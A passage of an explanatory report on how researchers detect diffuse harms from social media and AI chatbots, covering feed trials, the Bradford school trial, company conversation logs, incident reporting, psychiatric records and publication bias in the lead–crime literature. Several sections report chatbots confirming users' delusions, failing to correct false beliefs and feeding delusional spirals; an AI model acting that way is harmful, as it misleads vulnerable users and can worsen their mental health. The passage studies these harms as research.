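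Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and longer test in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They randomly assigned 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X to the ordinary feeds or to one of five alternatives for up to six months around the 2024 election. Some alternatives promoted compassionate or well-reasoned posts, and others added reliable news or political posts that might appeal to both parties. Across all five, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The researchers found no effect on well-being, and participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

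| Trial | Change to the feed | People | Duration | Effect on affective polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Newest posts first | About 23,000 on Facebook | 3 months | None detected |
| Guess and colleagues | No reshared posts | About 23,000 | 3 months | None detected |
| Nyhan and colleagues | About a third less like-minded content | 23,377 | 3 months | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Less hostile political content | 727 | 1 week | 2.1 degrees warmer to other party |
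| Piccardi and colleagues | More hostile political content | 529 | 1 week | 2.5 degrees colder to other party |
| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative rankings | 9,386 | Up to 6 months | Down 0.027 SD |

The newer results do not contradict the null results from 2020, because an effect of 0.027 SD is less than a quarter of the smallest effect that Nyhan and colleagues could rule out. But the new estimate is uncertain. Polarisation was one of ten main outcomes and only just reached statistical significance, and only 3,739 people answered the final survey. All five alternatives pointed in the same direction, which is encouraging, but they shared one comparison group, so they are not independent confirmations.

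Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, because their extension did not work on phones and because politicians and journalists would have a reason to write less divisive posts. They acknowledge that their design cannot test this. Writers might instead learn to phrase the same attacks in language that the software rates as compassionate.

Switching an algorithm off may also fail to undo its effects. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier et al., Nature, 2026) reports a seven-week trial in which switching the algorithm on moved users' opinions in a conservative direction. Switching it off did not move them back, apparently because users kept following the activists they had found through it. Neither change altered affective polarisation. The 2020 trials tested only what happened when people who had used Facebook's algorithm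 for years stopped using it, so they could have missed such an effect.

### People who would leave only together

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked more than 1,000 American college students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. If other students stayed on the platform, they wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram. Economists would normally conclude that the platforms were worth at least that much to their users.

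Bursztyn and colleagues then asked about an arrangement in which other students at the same university would deactivate too. On average, students would now *pay* $28 to have everyone, including themselves, off TikTok, and $10 for Instagram. The researchers call this a collective trap. People seem to use the platform partly to avoid being the only one who is not on it.

The formula at the start of this section can produce the same pattern. Suppose that using the platform raises a teenager's well-being by 0.04 SD because she is not left out (*δ* = 0.04), while everyone else's use lowers it by 0.14 SD (*γ* = −0.14). If everyone uses the platform, each teenager is 0.10 SD worse off than if it didn't exist. A teenager who leaves while the others stay loses another 0.04 SD. An ordinary deactivation trial would measure only this last loss, so the platform would appear to be good for its users.

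The experiment supports Haidt's argument that a teenager gains little by leaving a platform when their peers stay, but it measured what students wanted, not their mental health. The students may have misjudged what a month without TikTok would be like, and a month-long pause on one campus is different from the platform disappearing.

### Randomising whole groups

Spillover can be larger than a direct effect. *Social influence and political mobilization* describes an experiment in which researchers sent 61 million Facebook users a message on the day of the 2010 congressional elections encouraging them to vote. The message directly persuaded about 60,000 people to vote, and another 280,000 voted because a close friend had received it. The researchers measured this spillover by comparing the friends of people who had received the message with the friends of people who had not.

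Researchers can capture the effects of leaving together by randomly assigning whole schools, friendship groups or regions instead of individuals. If every pupil in some schools leaves a platform and every pupil in others stays, the difference in outcomes between the two groups of schools includes both the direct effect of leaving and any spillover between schoolmates.

This gives only the total effect. To separate its parts, researchers can randomly assign each school a share of pupils who will leave the platform, such as none, half or all, and then randomly choose which pupils leave. The table shows what they would find with the numbers from the collective trap, measured against a school without the platform.

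| Share of pupils still using the platform | Users' well-being (SD) | Non-users' well-being (SD) | School average (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −0.10 | No non-users | −0.10 |
| Half | −0.03 | −0.07 | −0.05 |
| None | No users | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In schools where half the pupils use the platform, users are 0.04 SD better off than non-users, which is the direct effect. Non-users in these schools are 0.07 SD worse off than pupils in schools where nobody uses the platform, which is the spillover from half the pupils using it. The school averages show that the platform does harm overall.

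The table assumes that the spillover grows in proportion to the number of users. It might instead appear only when nearly everyone uses the platform, or remain until nearly everyone leaves, so researchers would need to test groups with different shares of users. The groups also have to be fairly self-contained. Pupils have friends and siblings at other schools, and if spillovers cross between groups, the measured difference between them will usually understate the effect. Friendship groups are harder to separate than schools, while regions are more self-contained but few in number. Even an experiment on whole regions would not measure how a platform changes what influencers across the country choose to post.

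### The trial in Bradford

Researchers in Bradford, England, are using this approach in the IRL ("In Real Life") trial, led by Amy Orben, a psychologist at Cambridge, and Dan Lewer of the Born in Bradford research programme. The target is 4,000 pupils aged 12 to 15 (Born in Bradford, *The IRL trial*). According to the trial's registration (ISRCTN, *The IRL Trial*, 2026), the researchers will randomly assign 30 to 36 year groups in 10 to 12 schools, with at least one restricted and one unrestricted year group in each school.

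Pupils in the restricted year groups install an app that allows one hour of social media a day and blocks it between 9 p.m. and 7 a.m. The others install the same app, but it only records their use. After six weeks, the researchers will use questionnaires to compare the groups' anxiety, the main outcome, as well as their depression and well-being. The University of Cambridge's *Thousands of UK schoolchildren to take part in major study* says they will also examine sleep, bullying and time spent with friends and family.

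The trial was registered in July 2026. Pupils can enrol from September 2026 until the end of March 2027, and the trial is due to finish in May 2027. It has not yet produced results.

Because a year group contains most of a pupil's classmates, the trial should capture some of the benefit of cutting down together. Comparing year groups in the same school also removes differences between schools. But a 13-year-old whose use is restricted may have a sister or teammate whose use is not, so some of the effect could spill over to the comparison group. Everyone taking part in a restricted year group gets the same limit, so the trial cannot cleanly separate direct effects from spillover. Pupils will also know whether the app is limiting them, which may affect how they describe their anxiety. Six weeks may be enough to improve sleep, but it is short for friendships or social norms to change.

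The British government's plan to restrict social media for under-16s also complicates the trial. Manchester Metropolitan University's *Impact of under-16 social media restrictions on children’s mental health* (2026) gives spring 2027 as the planned start. If the rule took effect while the last schools were still in the trial, pupils in the unrestricted year groups might lose their accounts too, which would make the comparison much less informative.

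The university is also helping with a study of the restrictions themselves, which will survey 4,000 children and their parents before and after they take effect. Friends should lose access at the same time, so any change the survey finds would include spillover. But the rule will apply across the country at once, so the study will have the same weaknesses as other comparisons over time. If children evade the rule as easily as they have in Australia, there may be little effect to measure.

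### What a similar trial of companion chatbots would need

Companion chatbots may be easier to study in this way than feeds. A feed carries posts from all over the world, so restricting it in one school leaves most of its effects on society in place. If chatbots harm people who do not use them, it is probably by making friends who do use them less available or less willing to listen, and much of that would happen within a year group.

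Researchers would therefore have to measure every pupil, including those who never use a chatbot. Suppose a third of pupils use one as a companion, close to the share in Gallup's survey, and blocking it would improve each user's well-being by 0.15 SD. With no spillover, the year group's average would improve by only 0.05 SD. If the other two-thirds also improved, that would be evidence of spillover, which a study of users alone would miss.

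Deciding what to block is harder than for social media. A pupil can confide in the same assistant that helps with her algebra, so blocking only apps sold as companions would leave her exposure largely unchanged. Blocking every assistant would also change how pupils learn, so researchers could not tell whether better moods came from more time with friends or from less trouble with homework. A better test would give some year groups an assistant that helps with schoolwork but does not act as a friend, and give others the ordinary version.

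Taking an AI companion away from someone who depends on it could cause distress, as happened when Replika removed features and OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. It would also measure the effect of stopping rather than starting. Researchers could avoid both problems by recruiting year groups in which few children use companions yet and randomly choosing which year groups get access later. Parents would have to agree, and the delay would have to be long enough for friendships to develop differently.

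The companies would also have to tell researchers whenever they changed the model. Otherwise the comparison group's chatbot could become warmer or colder halfway through the trial, causing the same problem as in the Facebook study.

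## Usage records, incident reports and health surveillance

Trials are slow and expensive, and they test only for harms that researchers had in mind. Companies, hospitals and campaign groups already hold records of what happens when people use AI. These records can reveal unexpected problems, but each kind lacks something that researchers need to detect a diffuse harm.

| Source | What it contains | What it lacks |
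|---|---|---|
| Company logs | What users wrote, which model answered and when | Non-users, and users' health and lives outside the chat |
| Incident reports | Cases that someone found striking enough to report | The number of users, and most ordinary cases |
| Clinical records | Diagnoses, admissions and treatment | Most chatbot use, and people who never seek care |
| Representative surveys | Users and non-users in their true proportions | The conversations, and accurate amounts of use |

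Parikh and colleagues liken using company logs in health research to studying smoking with data only on people who buy cigarettes. Suppose a chatbot company's logs show that 50,000 of its 5 million users wrote last month that they felt lonely. That is 1% of users, but the logs contain no non-users, so they can't show the rate in the whole population or whether users are lonelier than other people. If the figure doubles the next year, the chatbot may have made people lonelier, or more people who were already lonely may have signed up.

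A representative survey includes non-users, but people misjudge how much they use their devices, so Parikh and colleagues want to check survey answers against data from phones. Surveys are also too small to find rare harms. The survey Parikh and colleagues analysed covered 1,163 American adults. If chatbots caused delusions in one adult in 10,000, a survey of that size would probably include no cases.

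### Worrying conversations in a company's logs

The largest study of harm in company logs comes from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning those that could lead someone to hold false beliefs, make moral judgments that were not really their own, or act against their values.

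A small AI model first discarded conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and kept about 110,000. A larger model then rated each remaining conversation from "none" to "severe" for each kind of risk. For false beliefs, a mild case might be a chatbot failing to correct a mistaken statistic, while a severe case might be a chatbot confirming a user's delusion about a government plot.

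The model found a severe risk of false beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. About 1 in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software development. Sharma and colleagues point out that low rates still matter when a chatbot is widely used. A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe risk of false beliefs.

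In a check on 50 conversations, the model gave exactly the same rating as a person 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. In a separate check, the small model had wrongly discarded about 12% of the conversations that the larger model would have rated moderate or severe.

These checks support the broad patterns, such as the difference between relationships and software, but not the exact rates. The 0.076% amounts to about 1,140 conversations, or 1% of those the larger model rated. If that model wrongly rated 1% of them as severe, errors alone could produce the whole figure, and a test on 50 conversations is too small to rule that out. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their numbers as precise.

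A conversation can be rated correctly without showing whether the user was harmed. A man whose chatbot agrees that his neighbours are spying on him may forget about it, or he may have already believed it for years. Sharma and colleagues therefore also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that the AI had written. They found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of regretted or misjudged actions in 0.018%. They think the true rates are probably higher, because people who are harmed may never return to tell the chatbot. This is plausible, but classification errors could also make the rates too high, and no transcript shows what the user would have believed without the chatbot.

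The rate per conversation also doesn't show how many people are affected. Suppose that every user has 1,000 conversations a year. If 1 conversation in 1,300 were severe and the risk were the same for everyone, more than half of users would have at least one severe conversation a year. But the rate would be almost the same if one user in 500 had a severe conversation every day and nobody else ever did. The study rated each conversation separately and did not follow users, so it cannot show whether the problem is widespread or concentrated in a few people.

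Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so to look for a trend, Sharma and colleagues instead used 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The share with moderate or severe risks rose, most sharply around June 2025. The chatbot may have become riskier, or users may have become more willing to confide in it. The mix of rated conversations may also have changed. For example, if 100 of 2,000 rated conversations are worrying and a better model then eliminates 1,000 complaints about wrong answers, the worrying share doubles from 5% to 10% even though there are still only 100 worrying conversations.

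Users gave a thumbs up to risky conversations more often than to conversations in general. A company relying on user ratings to find this kind of harm would therefore probably miss it.

### Signals in voluntary reports

Drug regulators have long had to work without knowing how many people took a drug. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of suspected side effects from doctors, patients and manufacturers. Researchers check whether one kind of problem makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug. *Postmarket safety profile of suicide/self-injury for GLP-1 receptor agonist* sets out the four counts needed for this comparison. The table applies it to invented reports about chatbots.

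| | Reports of delusions | Other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chatbot | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |
| All other chatbots | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Delusions make up 4% of the reports about the first chatbot and 1% of those about the others:

ratio = (40 / 1,000) / (100 / 10,000) = 4

Researchers often use the reporting odds ratio instead, which is 40/960 divided by 100/9,900, or about 4.1. Either result would be a signal, meaning a reason to investigate.

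The risk per user remains unknown. If the first chatbot had 20 million users and the others had 10 million between them, the first would have the lower rate of reported delusions, at 2 per million users against 10 per million, even though it has the signal. These rates still wouldn't measure risk, because nobody knows what share of cases people report. The ratio can also change for reasons unrelated to delusions. If the first chatbot's company fixed its billing system and 500 complaints about payments disappeared, delusions would make up 8% of its reports and the ratio would double to 8.

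Publicity alone can create a signal. In 2023, the European Medicines Agency investigated reports of suicidal thoughts among people taking semaglutide and similar drugs for diabetes and weight loss. *Comparative pharmacovigilance analysis of suicidality-related adverse events* concludes that reports probably increased because of the investigation, rather than because more cases occurred. Neither the European agency nor the FDA found grounds for new warnings. *Reporting patterns of suicide- and self-injury-related events involving liraglutide, semaglutide, and tirzepatide* reaches a similar conclusion and cites a pooled analysis of 12 studies that found no significant difference in suicidal thoughts or suicides between people on these drugs and people on other treatments for obesity or diabetes.

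The same could easily happen with chatbots. Suppose people have sent in 970 reports about the first chatbot, and 10 of them mention delusions. That is about 1%, the same as for the other chatbots, so there is no signal. A newspaper then publishes a story about delusions linked to this chatbot, and 30 people who had such an experience months ago decide to report it. Now 40 of 1,000 reports mention delusions and the ratio is 4, although the users' health has not changed.

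Voluntary reports work best for detecting rare and striking harms. *Real-world pharmacovigilance analysis of adverse events* notes that people may report conspicuous events, such as suicidal behaviour, more readily than inconspicuous ones. If a chatbot with a million users raises the number of users with an unusual delusion from 1 to 20, a psychiatrist who sees one of these patients may well suspect the chatbot and report it. If the chatbot instead raises the share of users with depression from 20% to 21%, 10,000 more people are depressed, but hardly anyone would file a report, because no depressed user can tell whether they would have been depressed anyway. And if every chatbot caused the same slight harm, comparing one chatbot's reports with the others' would give a ratio of 1, however many reports came in.

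Existing collections of chatbot incidents have the same limitations. The AI Incident Database, which covers all kinds of AI, relies largely on news stories, so its contents depend on what journalists find striking. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) describes the Human Line Project, a Canadian organisation that has received almost 450 accounts of delusional spirals. Most involve ChatGPT, but that may only be because it has more than 900 million weekly users. The project's founder says only about 5% of the conversations began with someone seeking therapy. This suggests that researchers should also study people who use chatbots for other purposes, although the people who submit accounts may not be typical.

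Such collections are valuable for their detail. In research that drew partly on the project, Jared Moore of Stanford University and his colleagues analysed nearly 400,000 messages from 19 people and found that users and chatbots both contributed to the delusions. This helps explain how a delusion might grow, but does not show how often this happens.

*Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* calls for a public register where health workers, users and relatives could report harm from chatbots, as they can for drugs. A register would be more useful if companies also had to publish how many people used each version of a chatbot, so that researchers could at least calculate reports per user.

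### Psychiatric records

Clinical records avoid some of the problems of voluntary reports, because staff write notes on every patient. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a search of the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in central Denmark for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". The researchers found 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have harmed them, most often by worsening delusions, and 32 who seemed to use chatbots constructively, such as for company or to understand their symptoms.

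The 38 patients are 0.07% of the total, but this figure doesn't measure the rate of harm, because staff had not routinely asked about chatbots and only 126 patients had notes that mentioned them. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* cites surveys in which roughly 25 to 50% of respondents used chatbots for their mental health, though some covered only existing chatbot users. If only 5% of the Danish patients had used one, that would be about 2,700 people, and the search would have missed nearly all of them. Mentions of chatbots rose over time, but Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the study, thinks this is partly because staff became more aware of them. The records also cannot show how the 38 patients would have fared without a chatbot.

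Clinicians could improve these records by asking patients about their chatbot use. The case report *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* suggests asking which models patients use, how often and for what, and how this affects their work and relationships. Clinicians would need to ask every patient, not just those with delusions. Otherwise the records would link chatbots to delusions merely because staff had asked only those patients about chatbots.

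*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, 2026) proposed a more complete system. Clinicians would file a brief report on each suspected case, and patients could agree to donate their chatbot transcripts. Ideally, researchers would link the transcripts to health records, including hospital admissions, changes in medication and self-harm. They could also run supervised experiments, for example comparing chatbots that agree with users to different degrees.

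Morrin and colleagues argue that transcripts alone are not enough, because two people can write much the same thing in very different states of mind, and the patients at highest risk sometimes say the least. They therefore suggest asking people after a conversation how certain they feel, whether they would consider evidence against their view, and how strongly they want to continue. They also suggest finding out how people slept that night. Finally, they want researchers to examine whole conversations, because harmful spirals often run to hundreds of messages over days or weeks.

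A system for tracking psychiatric illness linked to chatbots is meant to replace anecdotes with measurements of how often harm occurs and how large the effect is. Reports of suspected cases can't show how often harm occurs, so the system would also have to record chatbot use among patients who stayed well. Patients who donate transcripts may differ from those who are too ashamed or suspicious to do so. Even a complete system would mainly detect serious illness, since a teenager who has become slightly lonelier will probably never see a psychiatrist.

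### Following users and chatbots over time

Researchers need to measure ordinary users repeatedly to find smaller changes. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google Research and Google DeepMind, argues that AI developers should study how people change over months of use as well as whether each answer is safe. In its example, a user refers to depressive thoughts ten times. This may be curiosity if it happens in a single conversation, but a sign of worsening illness if it is spread over ten weekly conversations.

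Mitchell and colleagues want datasets that combine conversations with established questionnaires on topics such as loneliness and dependence. They are more cautious about software that estimates a person's state of mind from their writing, because someone who never mentions feeling low may still be depressed. Simulated users are no substitute for real ones, because they cannot reveal harms that are absent from the model's training data.

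Hours of use are a poor measure of AI's effects on thinking. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) recommends recording what people repeatedly do, such as whether they still define a problem themselves, write the first draft or check the answer. It also recommends testing them periodically without AI or with a model that stays the same. Otherwise, improvements in the AI could hide a decline in the person. If a student's essays with AI rise from 70 to 80 marks while her unaided essays fall from 60 to 55, someone who saw only the assisted work would think she had improved.

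Chatbots themselves also need monitoring. Metaxa and Engler (2026) propose asking chatbots the same questions every day or week and storing the answers, in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace). If nobody asks a question at the time, nobody can find out later how a chatbot would have answered it. Their system, AI Watchman, queries chatbots on hundreds of topics each week. In September 2025 it recorded a rise in GPT-5's refusals to answer questions about abortion, and the rise disappeared a week later.

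Answers vary even when the question and the model stay the same, so Metaxa and Engler recommend asking each question 15 to 25 times. Asking ten chatbots 300 questions 20 times each week would produce 60,000 answers a week. The archive would record what chatbots told people but not how it affected them. Chatbots also increasingly store information about their users, so a test account with no history may get different answers than someone who has confided in the same chatbot for two years.

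### What outside researchers can obtain

Researchers outside AI companies can query public models, run their own trials and analyse conversations that users have published or donated. But the companies own most of the long-term data on ordinary use, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge. Parikh and colleagues contrast this with drugs and pollution, where governments require reports that give researchers independent access to data. They want similar rules for AI, including compulsory data-sharing and registries of exposure.

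Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, researchers vetted by a national regulator can already request internal data from platforms and search engines designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The research must concern systemic risks, which include harm to children and to people's physical and mental well-being. The detailed procedure for these requests took effect in October 2025.

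These rules suit recommendation systems, because a researcher could ask which posts an algorithm showed to whom. They cover a chatbot only if it counts as a designated platform or search engine, or forms part of one. A companion app with 2 million users would fall outside them, even if its users talked to it for hours a day.

California's law on companion chatbots took effect in January 2026. As passed, it requires companies to report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, from July 2027, on how often their chatbots referred users to crisis services and how the companies handle users' suicidal thoughts. The reports do not have to state how many users a chatbot has. A rise from 10,000 to 20,000 referrals could mean that more users were suicidal, that the chatbot had more users or that its software had become better at recognising distress. Mills Rodrigo notes that New York's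 similar law has weaker reporting requirements.

Metaxa and Engler also want legal protection for researchers who test chatbots or study their users, because some social media companies have taken legal action against such work.

### Records to keep now

Researchers were able to measure lead in baby teeth that families had donated about 60 years earlier. Researchers studying AI will have only the records that companies and survey organisations decide to keep. Keeping the records listed in the table would make later studies possible.

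| Record | What it would allow researchers to do |
|---|---|
| Model version behind each conversation, with its hidden instructions, memory settings and safety filters | Separate the effects of different systems with the same product name |
| Date of every change, and which users received it | Compare users before and after a change, or with users who did not receive it |
| Number, length and time of day of each person's conversations | Study the amount and duration of use, including late-night use |
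| Purpose of each conversation | Distinguish companionship from homework or practical advice |
| A lasting code for each user, with consent to link it to other data | Follow the same person across years and into health or school records |

Records of which users received a change could be especially valuable, because companies often test a new version on a random group of users. If a company gave a warmer chatbot to a random half of its users for three months and kept a list of who received it, researchers could later compare the two halves as in a randomised trial, provided they could also measure the users' health.

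Keeping such records for decades risks exposing private information, because people tell chatbots things they would not tell their families. Much of the useful information could be kept without the text. Software could classify each conversation by purpose, add its length to the user's monthly total for that purpose and then delete what the person wrote. But researchers could then never reclassify the conversations. If they suspected in 2040 that flattery had done the harm, monthly totals for "companionship" and "homework" would be of little use. They would therefore also need a smaller archive of complete conversations from volunteers, with strict limits on access.

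AI companies cannot supply records of people who never use their products. National health surveys would have to collect that data by asking the same people about their AI use every year, including those who say they use none.

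## Publication bias and the pooling of studies

Better records would let more researchers study the effects of AI, but readers would still see mainly the results that researchers chose to write up and journals chose to publish. This publication bias can make a harmless exposure look harmful. Combining many studies does not remove the bias, because the unpublished results are still missing.

Higney and colleagues carried out the first meta-analysis of lead and crime, statistically pooling the results of earlier studies. They found 31 papers that had estimated the relationship. To put the results in a common unit, they used the partial correlation, which measures the strength of the link between lead and crime, from −1 to 1, with other variables held constant. They left out seven papers whose results they could not convert, five of them because the papers gave risk ratios without the underlying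 crime rate. The other 24 papers contained 542 estimates, because each covered several crimes, groups of people or statistical models.

They then drew a funnel plot, with each estimate's effect size on the horizontal axis and its precision, which is one divided by the standard error, on the vertical axis. If the estimates differ only by chance, the precise ones cluster at the top and the imprecise ones spread out equally to both sides at the bottom. In the lead plot, the imprecise estimates spread far to the right, towards a strong link between lead and crime, but hardly at all to the left.

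### How missing results leave a trace

Suppose that lead had no effect on crime, and that journals published a result only if it was more than 1.96 standard errors above zero, the usual threshold for statistical significance. Chance would carry 2.5% of studies past the threshold. The average among those studies is

average published effect / standard error = φ(1.96) / [1 − Φ(1.96)] = 0.0584 / 0.0250 ≈ 2.34

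where φ is the height of the bell curve at 1.96 and 1 − Φ is the area beyond it. Statisticians call this ratio the inverse Mills ratio. A small study has a large standard error, so it needs a large effect to get published, and the published effects grow in proportion to the error.

The main test for publication bias looks for this pattern by fitting a line to the published results:

published effect = *θ* + *β* × standard error + random error

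The slope *β* measures the bias, and the intercept *θ* estimates what a study with no error would find. The table shows the average published effect under this rule, first with no true effect and then with a true effect of 0.20. The last two rows show the estimates a researcher would get from the three averages in each column when giving precise studies more weight.

| Standard error | No true effect | True effect of 0.20 |
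|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Estimate from a straight line | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| Estimate using the squared error | 0.10 | 0.18 |

When there is no true effect, the straight line gives an estimate of zero at zero standard error, which correctly indicates that the published results are not evidence of an effect. When the true effect is 0.20, the line corrects too much, because precise studies pass the threshold almost every time and need hardly any correction. Replacing the standard error with its square gives a better estimate when the true effect is 0.20 but a worse one when there is no effect. Higney and colleagues therefore used both versions, along with five other tests.

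Two of those five were further variations on the line. Another kept only studies large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting the average effect. For this, Higney and colleagues used the higher of two candidate averages, which was more generous to the lead–crime hypothesis, because only the Swedish study of 800,000 children would have qualified under the lower one. The fourth, called "trim and fill", added 226 imaginary estimates to the sparse side of the funnel. The last gave extra weight to kinds of result that seemed less likely to be published.

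Six of the seven tests gave corrected partial correlations between −0.004 and 0.008, which is practically zero. The seventh gave −0.77, but its range was so wide that it included both zero and impossible values below −1.

The slope is a reason for caution about these corrected figures. In the simplest version of the test, the slope, *β*, was 5.0 (95% range about 2.5 to 7.5). If lead had no effect and journals had suppressed every result that was not significantly positive, the slope would have been 2.3. A version that allows for differences between studies gave 3.5 (1.8 to 5.2), which is compatible with 2.3. Suppressed results may explain part of the pattern, but the simplest version suggests that something else contributed.

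### Lopsided plots without missing studies

Real differences between studies can produce the same pattern even if researchers publish everything. Suppose one study compares 50 cities and finds a partial correlation of 0.40, with a standard error of 0.13. Another follows 10,000 people and finds 0.03, with a standard error of 0.01. Both values can be right, because averaging over a city removes most of the individual differences that hide the effect of lead in a single person. If the correlations are plotted against their standard errors, the line through the two points has a slope of about 3 and gives a correlation of about zero at zero standard error. The test would wrongly indicate severe publication bias and no effect of lead.

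Higney and colleagues recognised this problem and tried to separate publication bias from differences in study design. They recorded 19 features of each estimate, such as whether it concerned areas or individuals and whether the researchers had adjusted for income. Including or leaving out each feature gives 2¹⁹, or 524,288, possible models for the full sample. They ran all of these, plus models for smaller groups of studies, over a million in total. The table shows the average results from their January 2022 draft, after correction for publication bias.

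| Studies | Average partial correlation |
|---|---|
| All 24 | 0.16 |
| Simple associations | 0.29 |
| Quasi-experimental (seven studies) | 0.01 |
| Areas | 0.25 |
| Individuals | 0.03 |

The quasi-experimental studies used natural experiments or similar comparisons to deal with confounding. The contrast between 0.01 and 0.29 is the strongest evidence against the hypothesis, because it suggests that most of the association comes from poverty and other hidden causes. However, all seven studies had a positive average, and the simple mean of those averages is 0.04. The pooled figure is lower because it gives more weight to precise studies, and the Swedish study, at 0.003, was by far the most precise.

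The overall average of 0.16 is also less certain than a million models might suggest, because running more models cannot make up for having only 24 studies. The results had two peaks, one near zero and one around 0.2, and the average falls between them. When Higney and colleagues divided the studies by type of crime, the averages were 0.39 for violent crime, 0.58 for homicide and 0.75 for non-violent crime. About 14% of the models for non-violent crime gave values that are impossible for a correlation. The researchers warned that these figures may be unreliable.

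They suggest one way to reconcile the results for areas and individuals. About 5% of people commit half of all crime. If lead mainly affects how many people join that group, removing it could noticeably reduce a city's crime rate while barely changing the risk for a typical resident.

### Whether so few negative results are suspicious

Drum, who had popularised the lead hypothesis, responded on his blog, Jabberwocking, in *Has the Lead-Crime Hypothesis Been Debunked?* He argued that one would expect few negative results if lead has a substantial effect. If the true partial correlation were 0.33, studies would cluster around that value and hardly any would fall below zero. He also doubted that researchers would abandon studies that had taken them years, especially when so many sceptics would welcome a negative result.

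The statistical argument is correct for a large effect. If the true value is 0.33 and the standard error is 0.10, only about one study in 2,000 would come out negative, compared with 16% if both are 0.02. But the most precise studies found values close to zero, when they should also have found 0.33 if that were the effect everywhere. Drum conceded that the results do not really cluster around 0.33.

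His point about abandoned studies has some merit, but selective reporting within a study can also cause bias. The 24 papers averaged 23 estimates each. A researcher who tries several models and reports only those that show an effect can inflate the published effect.

In a later post on Jabberwocking, Drum accepted that there was probably some publication bias but did not think it was huge. He looked at a second funnel plot, which showed effects as elasticities instead of partial correlations, and judged it only slightly lopsided. Higney and colleagues also thought this plot looked less lopsided than the one for partial correlations. How much of the effect remains depends heavily on the choice of measure.

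### Partial correlation and elasticity

Reyes's study of American states has a typical partial correlation of about 0.06, which looks trivial, but its headline elasticity is large, at 0.8 (0.8% less violent crime for 1% less lead). Reyes told VerBruggen by email that the meta-analysis was interesting and seemed careful, but that economists generally find elasticities a useful way to think about effects. She remained confident that lead had a strong causal effect on violent crime, and said that research on lead and crime may be too varied to combine into a single figure.

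Both of her figures can be right, because they measure different things. The partial correlation depends only on *t*, which is the estimate divided by its standard error, and on the amount of data:

partial correlation = *t* / √(*t*² + *df*)

Here *df* is roughly the number of observations. Reyes's elasticity of 0.79 had a standard error of 0.40, so *t* was about 1.98. With 918 observations, the formula gives 0.065. This value measures how clearly the link stands out from everything else that affects crime, not the size of the change in crime.

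The two measures are related as follows:

elasticity = partial correlation × (*s*₁ / *s*₂)

where *s*₁ is the variation in crime that remains after adjusting for the other factors in the model, as a percentage of average crime, and *s*₂ is the same for lead. Suppose that after adjustment, crime still varies by 10% of its average but lead varies by only 0.75%. A partial correlation of 0.06 then corresponds to an elasticity of 0.06 × 10 / 0.75, or 0.8.

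The two measures can rank studies in opposite orders. A comparison of American counties by the sociologists Paul Stretesky and Michael Lynch had one of the larger partial correlations in the meta-analysis but one of the smaller elasticities. The table gives the median estimate from each study.

| Study | Partial correlation | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Stretesky and Lynch, American counties | 0.40 | 0.15 |
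| Fergusson and colleagues, Christchurch | 0.08 | 2.45 |
| Reyes, American states | 0.06 | 0.74 |
| Grönqvist and colleagues, Sweden | 0.002 | 0.04 |

The contrast between partial correlations of 0.16 for all studies and 0.01 for the quasi-experimental ones is weaker than it looks, because natural experiments use only a small part of the variation in lead. That lowers the partial correlation even if each unit of lead has just as much effect on crime. Five of the seven quasi-experimental studies gave enough information to calculate an elasticity, and their median estimates were not all close to zero, ranging from 0.04 in Sweden to 0.74 in Reyes's study.

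Publication bias also appears less severe when the effects are measured as elasticities. The average elasticity was 0.19 before correction, between 0.11 and 0.15 after correction in five of the seven tests, and near zero in the other two. By most of the tests, publication bias accounts for between a quarter and two-fifths of the apparent effect. But only 11 of the 24 papers could be included, and some of those with the largest partial correlations were left out because they did not report enough detail.

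### How the estimate changed between drafts

Researchers can use elasticities to estimate how much of the fall in crime was due to lead. In the January 2022 draft, Higney and colleagues used an average elasticity of 0.11. American children's median blood lead had fallen by 88% between 1976 and 2009, so they expected homicide to fall by 0.11 × 88, or about 10%. Homicide fell by 54% between its peak in 1989 and 2014, so lead would explain a little under a fifth of the decline.

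The journal article appeared in November 2022 with somewhat different figures, which Higney (2023), in *Life Unleaded*, his doctoral thesis, repeats.

| Version | Estimates | Average partial correlation | Elasticity | Share of the fall in US homicide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 draft | 529 | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.22 | 0–36% |
| January 2022 draft | 542 | 0.16 | 0.11 | About 20% |
| Journal article | 542 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 7–28% |

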